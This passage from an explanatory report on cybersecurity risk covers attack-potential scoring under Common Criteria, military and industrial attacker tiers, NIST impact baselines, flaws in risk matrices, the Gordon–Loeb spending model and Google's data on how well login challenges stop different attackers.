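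In 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that found a DES key in 56 hours. The table gave an average of three hours for a slightly larger budget. The paper had overestimated the speed of custom chips or underestimated their price, but it was right that DES could no longer keep out a company.

Key length measures only the effort of trying every key, and attackers look for easier methods. Blaze and colleagues assumed that no shortcut existed, but warned that cryptographers consider this assumption rash and that many would at least double the length. Mistakes in implementation can matter more than length. Two French graduate students used idle university computers to find a 40-bit key from Netscape's web browser in a few days. In the same year Ian Goldberg and David Wagner, students at Berkeley, showed that they could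 find one in under a minute. The browser generated its keys from guessable values such as the time of day, so a longer key made in the same way would have been little safer.

Quantum computers also upset the forecast, because they would change the method of attack as well as its speed. In 1996 Lov Grover of Bell Labs showed that a quantum computer could search N keys in roughly √N steps, which in theory halves the effective length of a symmetric key. Designers can easily compensate by doubling the length. Public-key systems, which use different keys to encrypt and decrypt, are more vulnerable. A large enough quantum computer could break the common ones with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994, and longer keys would not help much. Those systems need to be replaced, and their owners could not have worked out when from a rule about doubling every 18 months.

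### Adding up the difficulty of an attack

Common Criteria, an international standard for testing the security of computer products, scores attacks numerically, including the majority that don't involve searching through a list of keys. Under its evaluators' manual, *CEM:2022* (2022), a laboratory awards points for five things an attacker needs. The total is the "attack potential" that the attack requires.

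Suppose a payment terminal checks a digital signature before it accepts new software. An attacker disturbs the voltage of the terminal's chip during the check so that the terminal accepts forged software.

| Factor | Points available | The attack on the terminal | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find the weakness and use it | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | Three weeks | 4 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 | Proficient | 3 |
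| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 | Documents covered by a non-disclosure agreement | 3 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | Anyone can buy the terminal | 0 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 | Specialised electronics | 4 |
| Total | | | 14 |

A total of up to 9 is Basic, 10 to 13 is Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 is Moderate, 20 to 24 is High, and anything higher is beyond High. This attack therefore needs Moderate potential. If it works, the terminal can be rated as resisting only Enhanced-Basic attackers, because the easiest successful attack determines the rating.

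The same method can check a simple control. In the manual's example, users choose a code of at least four digits with no repeats and no runs such as 3456. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 four-digit codes without repeats, and removing the 14 runs leaves 5,026. An attacker needs 2,513 guesses on average and can make 60 an hour without locking the terminal, so the attack takes about 42 hours. It needs no skill, inside knowledge or special equipment, and the manual gives it one point.

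Common Criteria describes the point values as "not mathematically proven". Adding them treats a point for time as equal to a point for equipment, although nobody has shown that they are equal. A layman who needs more than six months with ordinary tools scores 19. An expert (6) who needs two weeks (2), sensitive documents (7) and specialised equipment (4) also scores 19, yet defenders probably shouldn't worry about the two equally. The method also rates each weakness separately, although one can make another easier to exploit, so evaluators have to consider combinations too.

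An attacker's motivation gets no points, because it is a poor guide to the probability of an attack unless it is extremely high or low. The people who write a product's security requirements are supposed to consider motivation earlier, when they decide how strong an attacker the product should resist.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sets out how evaluators score attacks on smart cards in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). They score the effort of finding an attack and the effort of repeating it on another card with the first attacker's written instructions, then add the two scores. If the first attacker extracts a master key that every card shares, repeating the attack adds no points. The agency also classes equipment by price, with anything up to €10,000 as standard, up to €200,000 as specialised, and anything more expensive as bespoke. It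 expects to revise these bands as tools become cheaper.

Each kind of product can have its own points and ratings, so totals from different tables are not comparable. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, lists 31 points as the minimum for High resistance in a smart card. An earlier presentation (GlobalPlatform, 2025) includes a voltage attack on a firmware check, scored on an EU table for hardware devices with security boxes. Finding the attack scored 14 points and repeating it scored another 14. The total of 28 meant Moderate resistance on that table, but it would be beyond High on the general table.

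### The Pentagon's six tiers

Under Common Criteria, evaluators start with an attack and work out who could carry it out, whereas a military planner has to start with the attackers. The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), written by a task force advising the US Secretary of Defense, sorted attackers into six tiers, much as RAND later sorted thieves of AI models into operational capacity classes.

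| Tier | What the attacker can do | What the task force advised |
|---|---|---|
| I | Run malicious code that other people wrote | Ordinary defences, properly carried out |
| II | Write tools that exploit publicly known flaws | Ordinary defences, properly carried out |
| III | Find and exploit unknown flaws | Better defences, plus plans to limit the damage |
| IV | Do the same with large, well-funded criminal or state teams | Better defences, plus plans to limit the damage |
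| V | Create flaws in products during design, manufacture or delivery | Deterrence, plus full protection for selected forces |
| VI | Combine cyberattacks with spies, bribery and military force, in many operations at once | Deterrence, plus full protection for selected forces |

These boundaries are useful because each changes what a defender can do. Software updates remove known flaws, so a careful organisation can deal with most of what Tiers I and II will try. Attackers in Tiers III and IV can use flaws that only they have found, which updates do not fix, so defenders also have to notice intruders and recover from them. Attackers in Tiers V and VI can spend billions of dollars and several years adding a flaw to soundly designed equipment, and a buyer who follows every rule may still install it.

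The Defense Science Board illustrated this with a Cold War operation. Between 1976 and 1984, Soviet agents got 16 altered IBM typewriters into the US Embassy in Moscow and the US Mission in Leningrad. They had replaced a metal bar in each with a lookalike that transmitted almost every keystroke to a nearby listening post. The Americans learned of it only through a tip from another country's intelligence service. Even then, about 25 engineers worked six days a week with X-ray equipment to find the device, and at first they argued over whether IBM had put it there.

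The task force considered it "neither feasible nor affordable" to protect every military system against such attackers. It recommended protecting the nuclear forces and a small part of the conventional ones, such as 20 named aircraft from a fleet of hundreds. Those aircraft would have separate communications and no other missions. This isolation would make them slightly less capable than the rest in normal times, but far more capable if an enemy disabled the shared networks in a war. The estimated cost of protecting the nuclear and selected conventional forces was more than $500 million a year, and the work would take three to five years. Better defences against the lower and middle tiers would cost less than $50 million a year and take 6 to 18 months.

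Under this plan, potential harm determines which assets get the strongest protection, and attacker capability determines how strong that protection should be. This suits deterrence, because only enough aircraft to threaten retaliation need to survive. It would be harder for an electricity company to copy, because protecting only a twentieth of its network would leave most of its customers without power after an attack on the rest.

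The advice for the lower tiers was weaker than it looks, because it relied on ordinary defences being "properly carried out", and the Pentagon's were not. Its own testers regularly broke into its networks with Tier I and II methods, including tools that anyone could download.

### Four levels for industrial plants

Industrial engineers use a similar scale for the computers that run pumps, turbines and chemical plants. The standard is IEC 62443, and its part on system requirements appeared in 2013. It defines four security levels by the violation each should prevent:

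| Level | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental violation, with no deliberate attacker | – | – | – |
| 2 | Simple | Low | General | Low |
| 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial systems | Moderate |
| 4 | Sophisticated | Extensive | Specific to industrial systems | High |

Each level adds to the requirements of the one below it. At level 1 a system must identify and authenticate the people who use it, and at level 2 it must identify and authenticate each person individually, which rules out shared accounts. Level 3 adds multi-factor authentication for anyone connecting from an untrusted network, and level 4 extends that to every network. Unlike the 1996 table, the standard gives no dollar figure for "moderate" resources. A committee used its judgment to match the list of controls to the description of the attacker.

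The standard usefully separates three meanings of "level". The target level is what the owner decides a part of the plant needs. The capability level is what a product can provide when configured correctly, and the achieved level is what the installed system provides. Suppose an owner sets a target of 3 for an emergency shutdown system and buys a controller capable of 3. If the installers give each engineer a separate account but never turn on multi-factor authentication for remote access, the system achieves only level 2 for identifying its users. The owner can then turn on multi-factor authentication or cut off remote access.

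That distinction could have helped UnitedHealth, whose company-wide rule on multi-factor authentication was in effect a target that one portal did not meet. The standard also sets levels separately for seven areas, including data confidentiality and system availability, so an owner does not have to buy strong encryption for a valve whose position does not need to be secret.

### Shared tools, insiders and secret methods

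Attackers can buy much of their capability, although all these scales treat it as their own. The Defense Science Board reported that attack toolkits cost between $40 and $4,000 and let almost anyone exploit known, unpatched flaws. It also warned that states may use criminal groups or other proxies, which gives middle-tier attackers access to higher-tier methods.

Once someone publishes full instructions and a working script for the attack on the payment terminal, a layman can repeat it in a day without any restricted documents. Only the specialised equipment still adds points, so the total falls from 14 to 4 and the required potential from Moderate to Basic, even though the terminal has not changed. The smart-card method partly accounts for this by assuming that the first attacker shares everything, but ENISA notes that rival criminal groups may not share with each other. An evaluator therefore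 has to choose between a rating that may be too pessimistic today and one that a single publication could make obsolete.

Insiders are hard to place on a scale that runs from weak to strong. An attack that takes an expert a week and requires critical design information, with easy access and ordinary tools, scores 1 + 6 + 11 + 1 + 0 = 19, the top of the Moderate range. For an employee who already has the information, the same attack scores only 8, which is Basic. In the six military tiers, bribed and blackmailed insiders appear at the top, as instruments of a state, but an angry technician can act alone.

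In 2000, Vitek Boden attacked the sewage system of Maroochy Shire, Australia, using a laptop and a radio to release about 800,000 litres of raw sewage. He had worked for the company that installed the system's controls. His means were simple and his resources low, as at level 2 of the industrial standard, but he had the specialised skills of level 3 and, by most accounts, a strong grudge. A plant owner who considers only outside attackers might reasonably choose level 2 and be unprepared for someone like him. Describing insiders and outsiders separately, as a nuclear design basis threat does, handles this better than a single scale of levels.

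Evidence is weakest for the top of each scale because the strongest attackers hide their capabilities. According to the Defense Science Board, they usually try simple methods first and keep their best ones in reserve, so a defender's records will show mostly low-tier attacks even when a high-tier attacker is responsible. The Board's task force called American intelligence on these opponents inadequate. It also found no measure in government, industry or universities that could directly determine or predict how secure a system was, and argued that tests can reveal a weakness but can't prove that a system is secure.

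An organisation can check a claim that its controls stop Tier II attackers by hiring testers and giving them Tier II tools. To check the same claim for Tier VI, it would need testers who know methods that a few governments keep secret and who have the time and money to alter its equipment before delivery. Most claims of protection at that level therefore rest on design arguments and on resistance to attacks that evaluators already know.

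## Impact baselines, risk scores and the price of protection since 2002

No government can write a separate description of the attacker for each of its thousands of civilian computer systems, so US federal agencies start from the harm an attack could cause. The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 required NIST to produce standards for sorting those systems into groups and minimum controls for each group. NIST's method takes almost no account of how likely an attack is. Many organisations add likelihood with a scoring grid called a risk matrix. In 2002, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, professors at the University of Maryland, published a formula that goes further by calculating how much to spend on security.

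### Rating the harm

NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004) has agencies separately rate the harm that would result if each type of information leaked (confidentiality), if someone wrongly changed or destroyed it (integrity), and if people could not get it when they needed it (availability).

| Rating | Adverse effect | The organisation's main functions | Harm to people |
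|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | Continue, but noticeably less effectively | Minor |
| Moderate | Serious | Continue, but significantly less effectively | Significant, without death or life-threatening injury |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | At least one stops | Severe or catastrophic, including death or life-threatening injury |

The definitions also cover financial loss, which can be minor, significant or major, but NIST attached no dollar figures to these words.

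One of NIST's examples is a control system at a power plant that distributes electricity to a large military installation. The system holds live sensor data and some routine office information.

| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Not applicable | High | High |
| Office information | Low | Low | Low |
| Whole system (highest rating in each column) | Low | High | High |
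| Whole system after the managers' review | Moderate | High | High |

A whole system never rates below low, because it always has passwords and similar information of its own to protect. The plant's managers raised the confidentiality rating to moderate because an intruder could learn how the system works.

The system's impact level is the highest of its three ratings, so this one is high-impact. NIST calls this the high water mark and justifies it on the grounds that one kind of failure tends to lead to others. Someone who steals an administrator's password, for example, can usually also change the data and shut the system down.

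The impact level selects one of three baselines in SP 800-53B, NIST's companion to its catalogue of controls. cyber.trackr.live's *Baseline coverage heat map* counts 149 items in the low baseline, 287 in the moderate one and 370 in the high one. These totals include enhancements, which are additions that strengthen a control. A separate privacy baseline, for systems that handle personal information, has 96 items.

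Those numbers are current because NIST (2025) did not change the baselines when it last revised the catalogue. The revision added three items as part of new guidance on deploying software patches securely, according to NIST's web page *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016, updated July 2026). No baseline includes them, so an agency uses them only if it chooses to.

The high water mark is easy to apply but coarse. In another example, NIST rates a law enforcement agency's investigative information high for confidentiality and moderate for integrity and availability. A system holding that information starts with the same 370 items as the power plant, although the main concern is secrecy for the police and continuous operation for the plant. The industrial standard IEC 62443 avoids this problem by setting a separate level for each of seven areas.

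The top rating is even coarser. A system whose failure could kill one person gets the same high rating, and starts with the same list of security measures, as one whose failure could kill 10,000.

### Adjusting the baseline

Agencies start from the baseline and tailor it. The managers of the power plant might first identify controls that others already provide, such as the guards at the site entrance. They could drop the rules for wireless access if the system has none. The high baseline calls for screens that lock when idle, but a locked screen could delay an operator in an emergency, so the plant might leave its screens unlocked and instead restrict who enters the control room. The managers would also fill in details that NIST leaves open, such as how many failed logins should lock an account. They have to record a reason for everything they remove and get the responsible officials to approve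 the changes, and they cannot remove a control that the law requires.

For this plant, the most important step is adding controls. NIST built the baselines for general-purpose, networked systems with many users, and the threats it lists as not addressed include insiders and "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and well-funded attackers who stay inside a network for a long time. A foreign military service might well want to cut the power to a base, so even with all 370 items in place, the plant may be open to the attackers it has most reason to fear. An agency that rates its systems by harm still has to think about attackers, because the baselines were written with only some of them in mind.

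All of this depends on agencies tailoring their controls. According to *Step 2 Specify Controls*, a guide from HITRUST, organisations tailor inconsistently and more often than not skip the step. The guide gives no figures for this, and HITRUST has an interest in the conclusion because it has its own control framework. The claim is still plausible, because officials must justify in writing any control they remove but don't have to explain keeping the whole list.

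### Scoring likelihood against impact

Agencies are supposed to combine the impact rating with information about threats and vulnerabilities when they assess risk, but the rating alone selects the baseline. A risk matrix gives likelihood the same weight as impact. It is a grid with bands of likelihood on one side and bands of impact on the other. Each risk goes into a cell that has a colour or a score, often the product of the two band numbers. Matrices appear in military standards, company risk registers and the British government's National Risk Register.

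Cox (2008) analysed the mathematics of risk matrices in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that they can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose both axes of a matrix run from 0 to 1 in five equal bands, with band 1 covering 0 to 0.2, band 2 covering 0.2 to 0.4, and so on.

| | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Likelihood × impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.61 (band 4) | 0.21 (band 2) | 4 × 2 = 8 | 0.13 |
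| Risk B | 0.39 (band 2) | 0.59 (band 3) | 2 × 3 = 6 | 0.23 |

Risk A has the higher score, but risk B has almost twice the expected harm. A lies just above the bottom of both its bands and B just below the top of both its own, and the score does not reflect where a risk falls within its bands. Expected harm can range from 0.12 to 0.32 in A's cell and from 0.08 to 0.24 in B's. Wherever two ranges overlap like this, the scores may put the risks in the wrong order.

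A matrix also gives the same score to different risks in the same cell. A risk with likelihood and impact both at 0.21 scores 4, and so does one with both at 0.39, although the second has more than three times the expected harm. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10%.

Matrices do worst when likely events tend to be mild and severe ones tend to be rare. For example, a small matrix with two bands on each axis, divided at 0.5, might rate a risk "medium" if either its likelihood or its impact is above 0.5, and "low" if neither is. Suppose the likelihood and impact of every risk add up to 0.75. A risk at (0.3, 0.45) is rated low, with a product of 0.135, while a risk at (0.6, 0.15) is rated medium, with a product of only 0.09. Every medium risk is then smaller than every low one.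 Cox called matrices "worse than useless" in this situation, where a manager who always treats the medium risk first is always wrong, but one who tosses a coin is right half the time.

According to the blog Eight to Late (2009), such patterns are quite common because many organisations face both frequent small losses and rare large ones. The clinic, which faced both misdirected files and a foreign intelligence service, was one of them.

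Cox also objected to using any ranked list to decide what to buy. Organisations often start at the top of the list and work down until the money runs out. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, showed that this can fail to give the best set of measures when their uncertain benefits are correlated. If the two highest-ranked measures depend on the same guess about how attackers will get in, for example, a wrong guess wastes both. A cautious manager might do better with the first and the fifth, but a list that scores each measure separately doesn't show this.

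### Who is filling in the matrix, and who is reading it

The arithmetic depends on people agreeing which cell a risk belongs in. In *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, Ball and Watt (2013) studied hazards in public leisure activities and travel. They found that assessors could give the same hazard vastly different ratings, which stayed widely scattered even after long reflection and learning. They traced the disagreement to differences in beliefs and worldview that assessors seldom stated. Security assessors probably do no better, because attacks are harder to rate than accidents.

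People also have trouble reading risk matrices. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments with 2,699 people in total. In the first, 1,426 people, representative of the British population by age and sex, each learned about hypothetical flood risks from a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew towards the high end, or a short paragraph of text. They then answered 18 questions comparing risks, such as which of two risks the local government had reduced more. According to a leaflet from the Winton Centre, the Cambridge group that ran the research, people who saw the standard matrix got seven of the 18 right.

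The main difficulty was the likelihood scale, which the researchers took from the National Risk Register. Each band is five times as likely as the one below, from less than 1 in 500 to more than 125 in 500. Moving a risk from the fourth band to the third can therefore remove 25 times as much probability as moving it from the second to the first, but both look like one step. Labelling the bands 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5 helped people understand this. Even so, the matrix was not always better than the paragraph of text.

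Multiplying band numbers on such scales is also wrong. If the impact bands grow fivefold as well, a risk in likelihood band 1 and impact band 5 has about the same expected loss as one in band 3 on both axes. Multiplying the band numbers gives these risks scores of 5 and 9. Adding them correctly gives both a score of 6, because adding band numbers on such scales corresponds to multiplying the likelihoods and impacts they represent. The band numbers in the National Bureau of Standards' 1979 grid, where losses rise in powers of ten, should also be added.

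The Winton Centre found that people preferred actions that moved a risk from one colour to another on a risk matrix, and that highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias. A board might therefore pay for a small reduction that turns a risk from red to yellow and reject a much larger one that leaves it red. The colours can also be inconsistent. JPT, an oil-industry magazine, reported on a review of published matrices in which most had this fault, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

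The participants in the British experiments were members of the public, not risk managers, so the results apply more to ministers, directors and others who only occasionally read matrices than to the specialists who draw them.

### What the defenders reply

Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, accepts many of the criticisms but argues that matrices work well for getting quick results from a group in a workshop and for presenting complicated information. He says they can mislead when the people using them are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda. His defence answers the complaint about inconsistent ratings better than the complaint about arithmetic. In the example of A and B, both risks had exact values, so bias and inexperience did not affect the ratings, but the scores still put the risks in the wrong order.

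A better defence is that a matrix can be reliable if its users expect less from it. As Eight to Late explains, Cox set a minimum condition, weak consistency, which requires every risk in the top colour to be larger than every risk in the bottom colour. A and B could then both be yellow, but one could not be red while the other was green. Managers could use such a matrix to separate the worst risks from the trivial ones, but would have to analyse everything in the middle some other way. Cox advised caution and careful explanation of the judgments behind each rating, and did not call for a ban. He also pointed out that hardly anyone had rigorously tested whether matrices improve decisions, which leaves a gap in both the case for them and the case against them.

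Weather forecasters may have the best chance of testing whether risk ratings are right, because they see many storms a year. A security team that rates a state attack as "unlikely" may wait decades to find out. In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025) of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology propose a way to build warnings from forecast probabilities and then check them against what happened.

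### A formula for how much to spend

Neither a baseline nor a matrix includes the cost of protection. The Gordon–Loeb model was an attempt to work out the best amount to spend on one asset. It needs the loss from a breach (L), the probability of a breach with no extra spending (v), and a function S(z) for the probability that remains after spending z dollars. One of the two functions that Gordon and Loeb used is

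S(z) = v / (αz + 1)^β

The constants α and β describe how effectively spending reduces the probability. If β is 1, the first 1/α dollars halve it, and each further dollar reduces it by less than the one before.

The firm wants the lowest total of expected loss and spending, S(z)L + z. The total is lowest where one more dollar of spending saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives

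αβvL / (αz + 1)^(β+1) = 1, so z* = [(αβvL)^(1/(β+1)) − 1] / α

If αβvL is 1 or less, even the first dollar saves no more than it costs, and the firm should spend nothing.

If L is $1,000,000, v is 0.6, α is 0.0001 and β is 1, then αβvL is 60 and its square root is about 7.75. Subtracting 1 and dividing by α gives a z* of about $67,500.

| Spending | Probability of a breach | Expected loss | Total |
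|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 60% | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| $30,000 | 15% | $150,000 | $180,000 |
| $67,500 | 7.7% | $77,400 | $144,900 |
| $100,000 | 5.5% | $54,500 | $154,500 |
| $200,000 | 2.9% | $28,600 | $228,600 |

The best amount is 11% of the original expected loss of $600,000. To find the largest share that could ever be worth spending, write u for αz + 1. The condition for the best amount becomes αvL = u^(β+1)/β, and z is (u − 1)/α. Dividing z by vL gives

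share = β(u − 1) / u^(β+1)

This is greatest when u = (β + 1)/β, and substituting that value gives

largest share = (β / (β + 1))^(β+1)

The result is 25% for a β of 1, 29.6% for 2, 33.5% for 5 and 35.0% for 10. As β grows, it approaches but never reaches 1/e, or about 37%. Gordon and Loeb found the same limit for their second function, and this limit became the model's best-known result.

The 37% is an upper limit, though people can easily mistake it for a recommended budget. In the example above, a firm that spent 37% would pay about $221,000, and its total cost would be about $102,000 higher than at the best amount. Spending near the limit is best only for particular combinations of loss and effectiveness. With β at 1 and α at 0.0001, the best share peaks at 25%, when the expected loss is $40,000. Above that, larger expected losses justify more spending but a smaller share of the loss.

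### Why the weakest asset may not get the most money

With the function above, a more vulnerable asset always deserves at least as much spending as a less vulnerable one with the same value. Gordon and Loeb's second function gives a different answer:

S(z) = v^(αz+1)

With L at $1,000,000 again and α at 0.00001, the best amount to spend is about $73,000 for an asset with a 20% chance of a breach, $179,000 at 50%, $260,000 at 80% and zero at 90%. The first $10,000 would reduce a 50% chance to 46.7%, which lowers the expected loss by about $33,000. The same money would reduce a 90% chance only to 89.1%, because fixing one of many weaknesses hardly makes an asset safer. That lowers the expected loss by about $9,400, which is less than the $10,000 spent.

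The same conclusion can follow from the opposite assumption, that very vulnerable databases are the easiest to improve. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model, uses this assumption in an example of an imaginary manufacturer that sorts its databases by value and vulnerability and buys protection in units of $1 million. For a database worth $100 million, the first million cuts the chance of a breach from 80% to 10%, and the firm stops after $3 million because the next million would save only about $600,000. If the chance starts at 60%, protection reduces it more slowly and the firm spends $4 million.

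A firm may be right to spend less on a very weak asset, either because protecting it is hopeless or because it is cheap to fix. These cases have very different practical consequences, and the firm needs evidence of how well controls work on that asset to tell them apart. If protection is hopeless, the formula's result of zero spending is incomplete, because the firm could move the data somewhere safer or stop collecting it.

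Both versions assume that spending does not affect whether anyone attacks. *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System* (Kanai and Matsuura, 2026) describes an earlier extension by Matsuura in which spending also makes attacks less likely. If this deterrent effect is strong enough, heavy spending on very vulnerable assets is worthwhile again.

### Where the 37% limit fails

Mathematicians later showed that the limit holds for a much wider set of breach functions, those that are log-convex. In a log-convex function, each extra dollar removes at most the same proportion of the remaining risk as the dollar before it. Many controls do not meet this condition. *Investing in Cybersecurity* acknowledges that Willemson and Hausken found functions for which the limit does not hold. In some of Hausken's functions, returns on spending rise before they fall.

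An isolated network is a simple example, because it protects nothing until someone disconnects the last cable. Suppose it costs $500,000 and, once complete, cuts a firm's expected loss from $600,000 to $10,000. The firm should build it, which means spending 83% of its original expected loss. Spending half as much would buy no protection. Much of the protection against strong attackers probably works this way, since they look for any route still open.

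The optimal amount to spend on security is also higher when attackers respond to defences. *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023) keeps Gordon and Loeb's functions but adds an attacker who sees how good the defences are and then decides how many times to attack. Each attempt costs the attacker money, and the attacker needs only one to succeed.

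In one of Ebel and Mitra's examples, converted into dollars, a breach would cost the defender $1 million and earn the attacker $1 million. Each attempt costs the attacker $100,000 and at first has a 75% chance of success, which the defender can halve by spending $100,000. Under the original Gordon–Loeb formula, the defender should spend $174,000, which reduces the chance per attempt to 27%. But the attacker then plans about four attempts instead of two, so the overall chance of a breach is still 69%, and the defender's expected total cost is $861,000. If the defender instead spends $688,000, which Ebel and Mitra call the price of deterrence, each attempt has less than a 10% chance of success. The attacker gives up because an attempt now costs more than it is expected to earn, and the defender saves $173,000 compared with the expected cost of the first plan. Ebel and Mitra found that in some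 cases it could be rational to spend nearly the whole potential loss.

Their model also suggests that partial protection is a poor choice. As the defender spends more, the attacker at first tries harder and only later gives up. A small change in the starting vulnerability can therefore shift the best choice from full deterrence to little or no spending, and a firm that slightly misjudges its vulnerability could choose the wrong level of protection.

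The result depends on an attacker who wants money, can estimate the defences and stops when an attack no longer pays, and on a defender who knows the attacker's costs and gains. Ebel and Mitra planned against the best response of a rational attacker, which is more demanding than Gordon and Loeb's fixed probability but not the worst case. They left irrational attackers to future work. An intelligence service may be rational, but it values the data in ways the defender can't price, so a deterrent calculated for a criminal gang would probably not stop it.

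### Losses that fall on other people

In the basic model, a firm counts only its own losses. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues later extended the model to include losses to others. The formula stays the same, except that L becomes the firm's own loss plus the loss to others.

In the earlier example, a firm should spend $67,500 to protect itself against a loss of $1 million. If a breach would also cost its customers $9 million, the total loss is ten times as large, and the best amount for society is about $235,000. The extra $167,500 would reduce the customers' expected losses by about $477,000 but the firm's by only about $53,000, so a firm acting in its own interest will not spend it. Firms can therefore make sensible decisions for themselves and still spend too little in total.

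Threat shifting can have the opposite effect, because some protection only sends attackers to somebody else. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (Farrow and Szanton, 2016) extended the model to cover this diversion. Where the diversion is strong, the firm gains more from its spending than society does, and it may spend too much on the wrong kind of control. The paper also used legal cases to estimate how large the losses to others are and how far courts make firms bear them.

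Governments can push firms to spend more on security by rating them publicly. In December 2025, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry announced plans for a system in which companies earn three, four or five stars for security and buyers can check their suppliers' ratings. Three stars require a self-assessment confirmed by a security expert, and four require certification by an outside body. Kanai and Matsuura built these tiers into the Gordon–Loeb framework. In their simulations, firms join the scheme because they fear losing customers and move up because they hope to gain new ones. Generous subsidies for the lowest rating can leave firms stuck there, since the next tier then looks expensive. The researchers had no data yet on how real companies respond, but the problem could arise in any tier system that rewards firms for reaching the minimum.

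### A firm whose failure could be catastrophic

Consider a company worth $20 billion whose failure could do $1 trillion of harm, nearly all of it to other people. If the chance of that is 1 in 1,000, society's expected loss is $1 billion, and spending up to about 37% of that, or $368 million, on protection could be worthwhile for society. The company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $20 million, and it could justify spending at most $7.4 million to its shareholders, one fiftieth as much. Legal liability alone can't close this gap, because a bankrupt company can't pay further damages, but requiring the company to install particular protection could do more.

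The model shows the size of this gap and can help the company compare controls, since each dollar should go where it removes the most expected harm. It is much less useful for deciding how much to spend in total, because there is no record of such failures from which to estimate the 1 in 1,000 chance. If the true chance is 1 in 100, the limit for society is $3.7 billion, and if it is 1 in 10,000, the limit is $37 million. A reasonable expert might defend either estimate, so the formula does little to stop the company from choosing the one that suits its budget.

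The calculation gives rare catastrophes no extra weight, a drawback Soo Hoo also found in expected loss. Ebel and Mitra's defender is risk-neutral in the same way, and they suggest studying a risk-averse one.

A regulator could instead set the highest acceptable probability of failure and have the company find the cheapest way to meet it. Nuclear security rules similarly require an operator to be able to defeat a specified attacker. In the earlier example, with a 60% chance of a breach, reducing the chance to 0.1% would take about $6 million instead of $67,500. Under the Gordon–Loeb formula, spending that much would be optimal only if the loss from a breach were about $6 billion.

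Even the $6 million figure depends on the curve keeping its shape from 60% to 0.1%. Gordon and Loeb chose their functions because they were simple and had diminishing returns, and did not fit them to breach records. A firm can sometimes check whether its first $30,000 made a difference, but it has almost no way to check whether its last million reduced the chance of a catastrophe from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000.

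## Field evidence on which controls stop which attackers

The clinic example used a made-up figure for how well multi-factor authentication stops a gang, but companies that run login systems for hundreds of millions of accounts can measure how well it works in practice. Google and Microsoft have both published results, and Google's show that its effectiveness depends heavily on who is attacking.

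### One login check, three kinds of attacker

When someone signs in to a Google account from an unusual place, Google may ask for a second proof of identity, known as a login challenge. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) covers challenges that attackers faced between February and May 2018. Automated bots faced 300,000 of them. Phishers, who trick people into typing their passwords into fake pages, faced 50,867. Attackers who targeted particular victims faced 453, on 214 accounts.

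The table gives the share of challenges that attackers did not pass, with 95% error margins in percentage points. A dash means fewer than ten cases.

| Challenge | Bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security key | 100% (±25) | 100% (±28) | – (both of two attacks failed) |
| Prompt on the owner's phone | 100% (±1) | 99% (±1) | 90% (±9) |
| Code by text message | 100% (±1) | 96% (±1) | 76% (±6) |
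| Code to a backup email address | 100% (±1) | 92% (±3) | – |
| Naming the backup email address | 73% (±2) | 68% (±1) | 79% (±26) |
| Naming the owner's phone number | 100% (±16) | 26% (±1) | 50% (±20) |
| Naming the last login location | 100% (±28) | 10% (±2) | – |

Asking for the account owner's phone number stopped every bot in the sample but only about a quarter of the phishers. Bots mostly use leaked password lists, while a phisher can also ask for the phone number on the fake login page. Bulk phishers got past text-message codes 4% of the time, compared with 24% for targeted attackers.

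An attacker can also use a fake page to collect the code and then enter it at Google before it expires. A phone prompt makes this harder because it shows the owner what kind of device is signing in and from where. A security key, a small device that the owner connects to the computer or phone, checks the website's address and will not give a fake site a valid response. A rule that requires only "multi-factor authentication" does not distinguish between these controls.

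There is little evidence that security keys stop targeted attackers. Keys that stopped only half of such attacks would still stop two in a row a quarter of the time. The case for using them depends more on how they work than on this sample.

These figures are also rates per challenge, and a determined attacker may face several. Successful targeted attacks took between one and nine challenges. If a text-message code stopped 76% of attempts and each attempt were independent, an attacker with four attempts would get in 67% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and repeated attempts give Google time to impose stricter checks, but the 76% rate is still weak evidence that a particular victim is safe.

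Stronger challenges were also harder for account owners to pass. In an experiment with people signing in from familiar devices, 64% passed the phone-number question, 45% the text-message code and 35% the phone prompt. They could skip the challenge after five seconds, so these rates are probably lower than in ordinary use. Over 97% of users who faced a challenge got into their accounts within a short time. The phone-number question, which was the easiest for owners, was also among the easiest for phishers.

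The sample has other weaknesses. It covers only attackers whom Google could identify, and some bots may have been checking passwords without trying to pass the challenge. Google also gives each account the strongest challenge its owner should be able to meet, so users who got phone prompts differed from those who got questions. The attacks also date from 2018.

### Microsoft's count of compromised accounts

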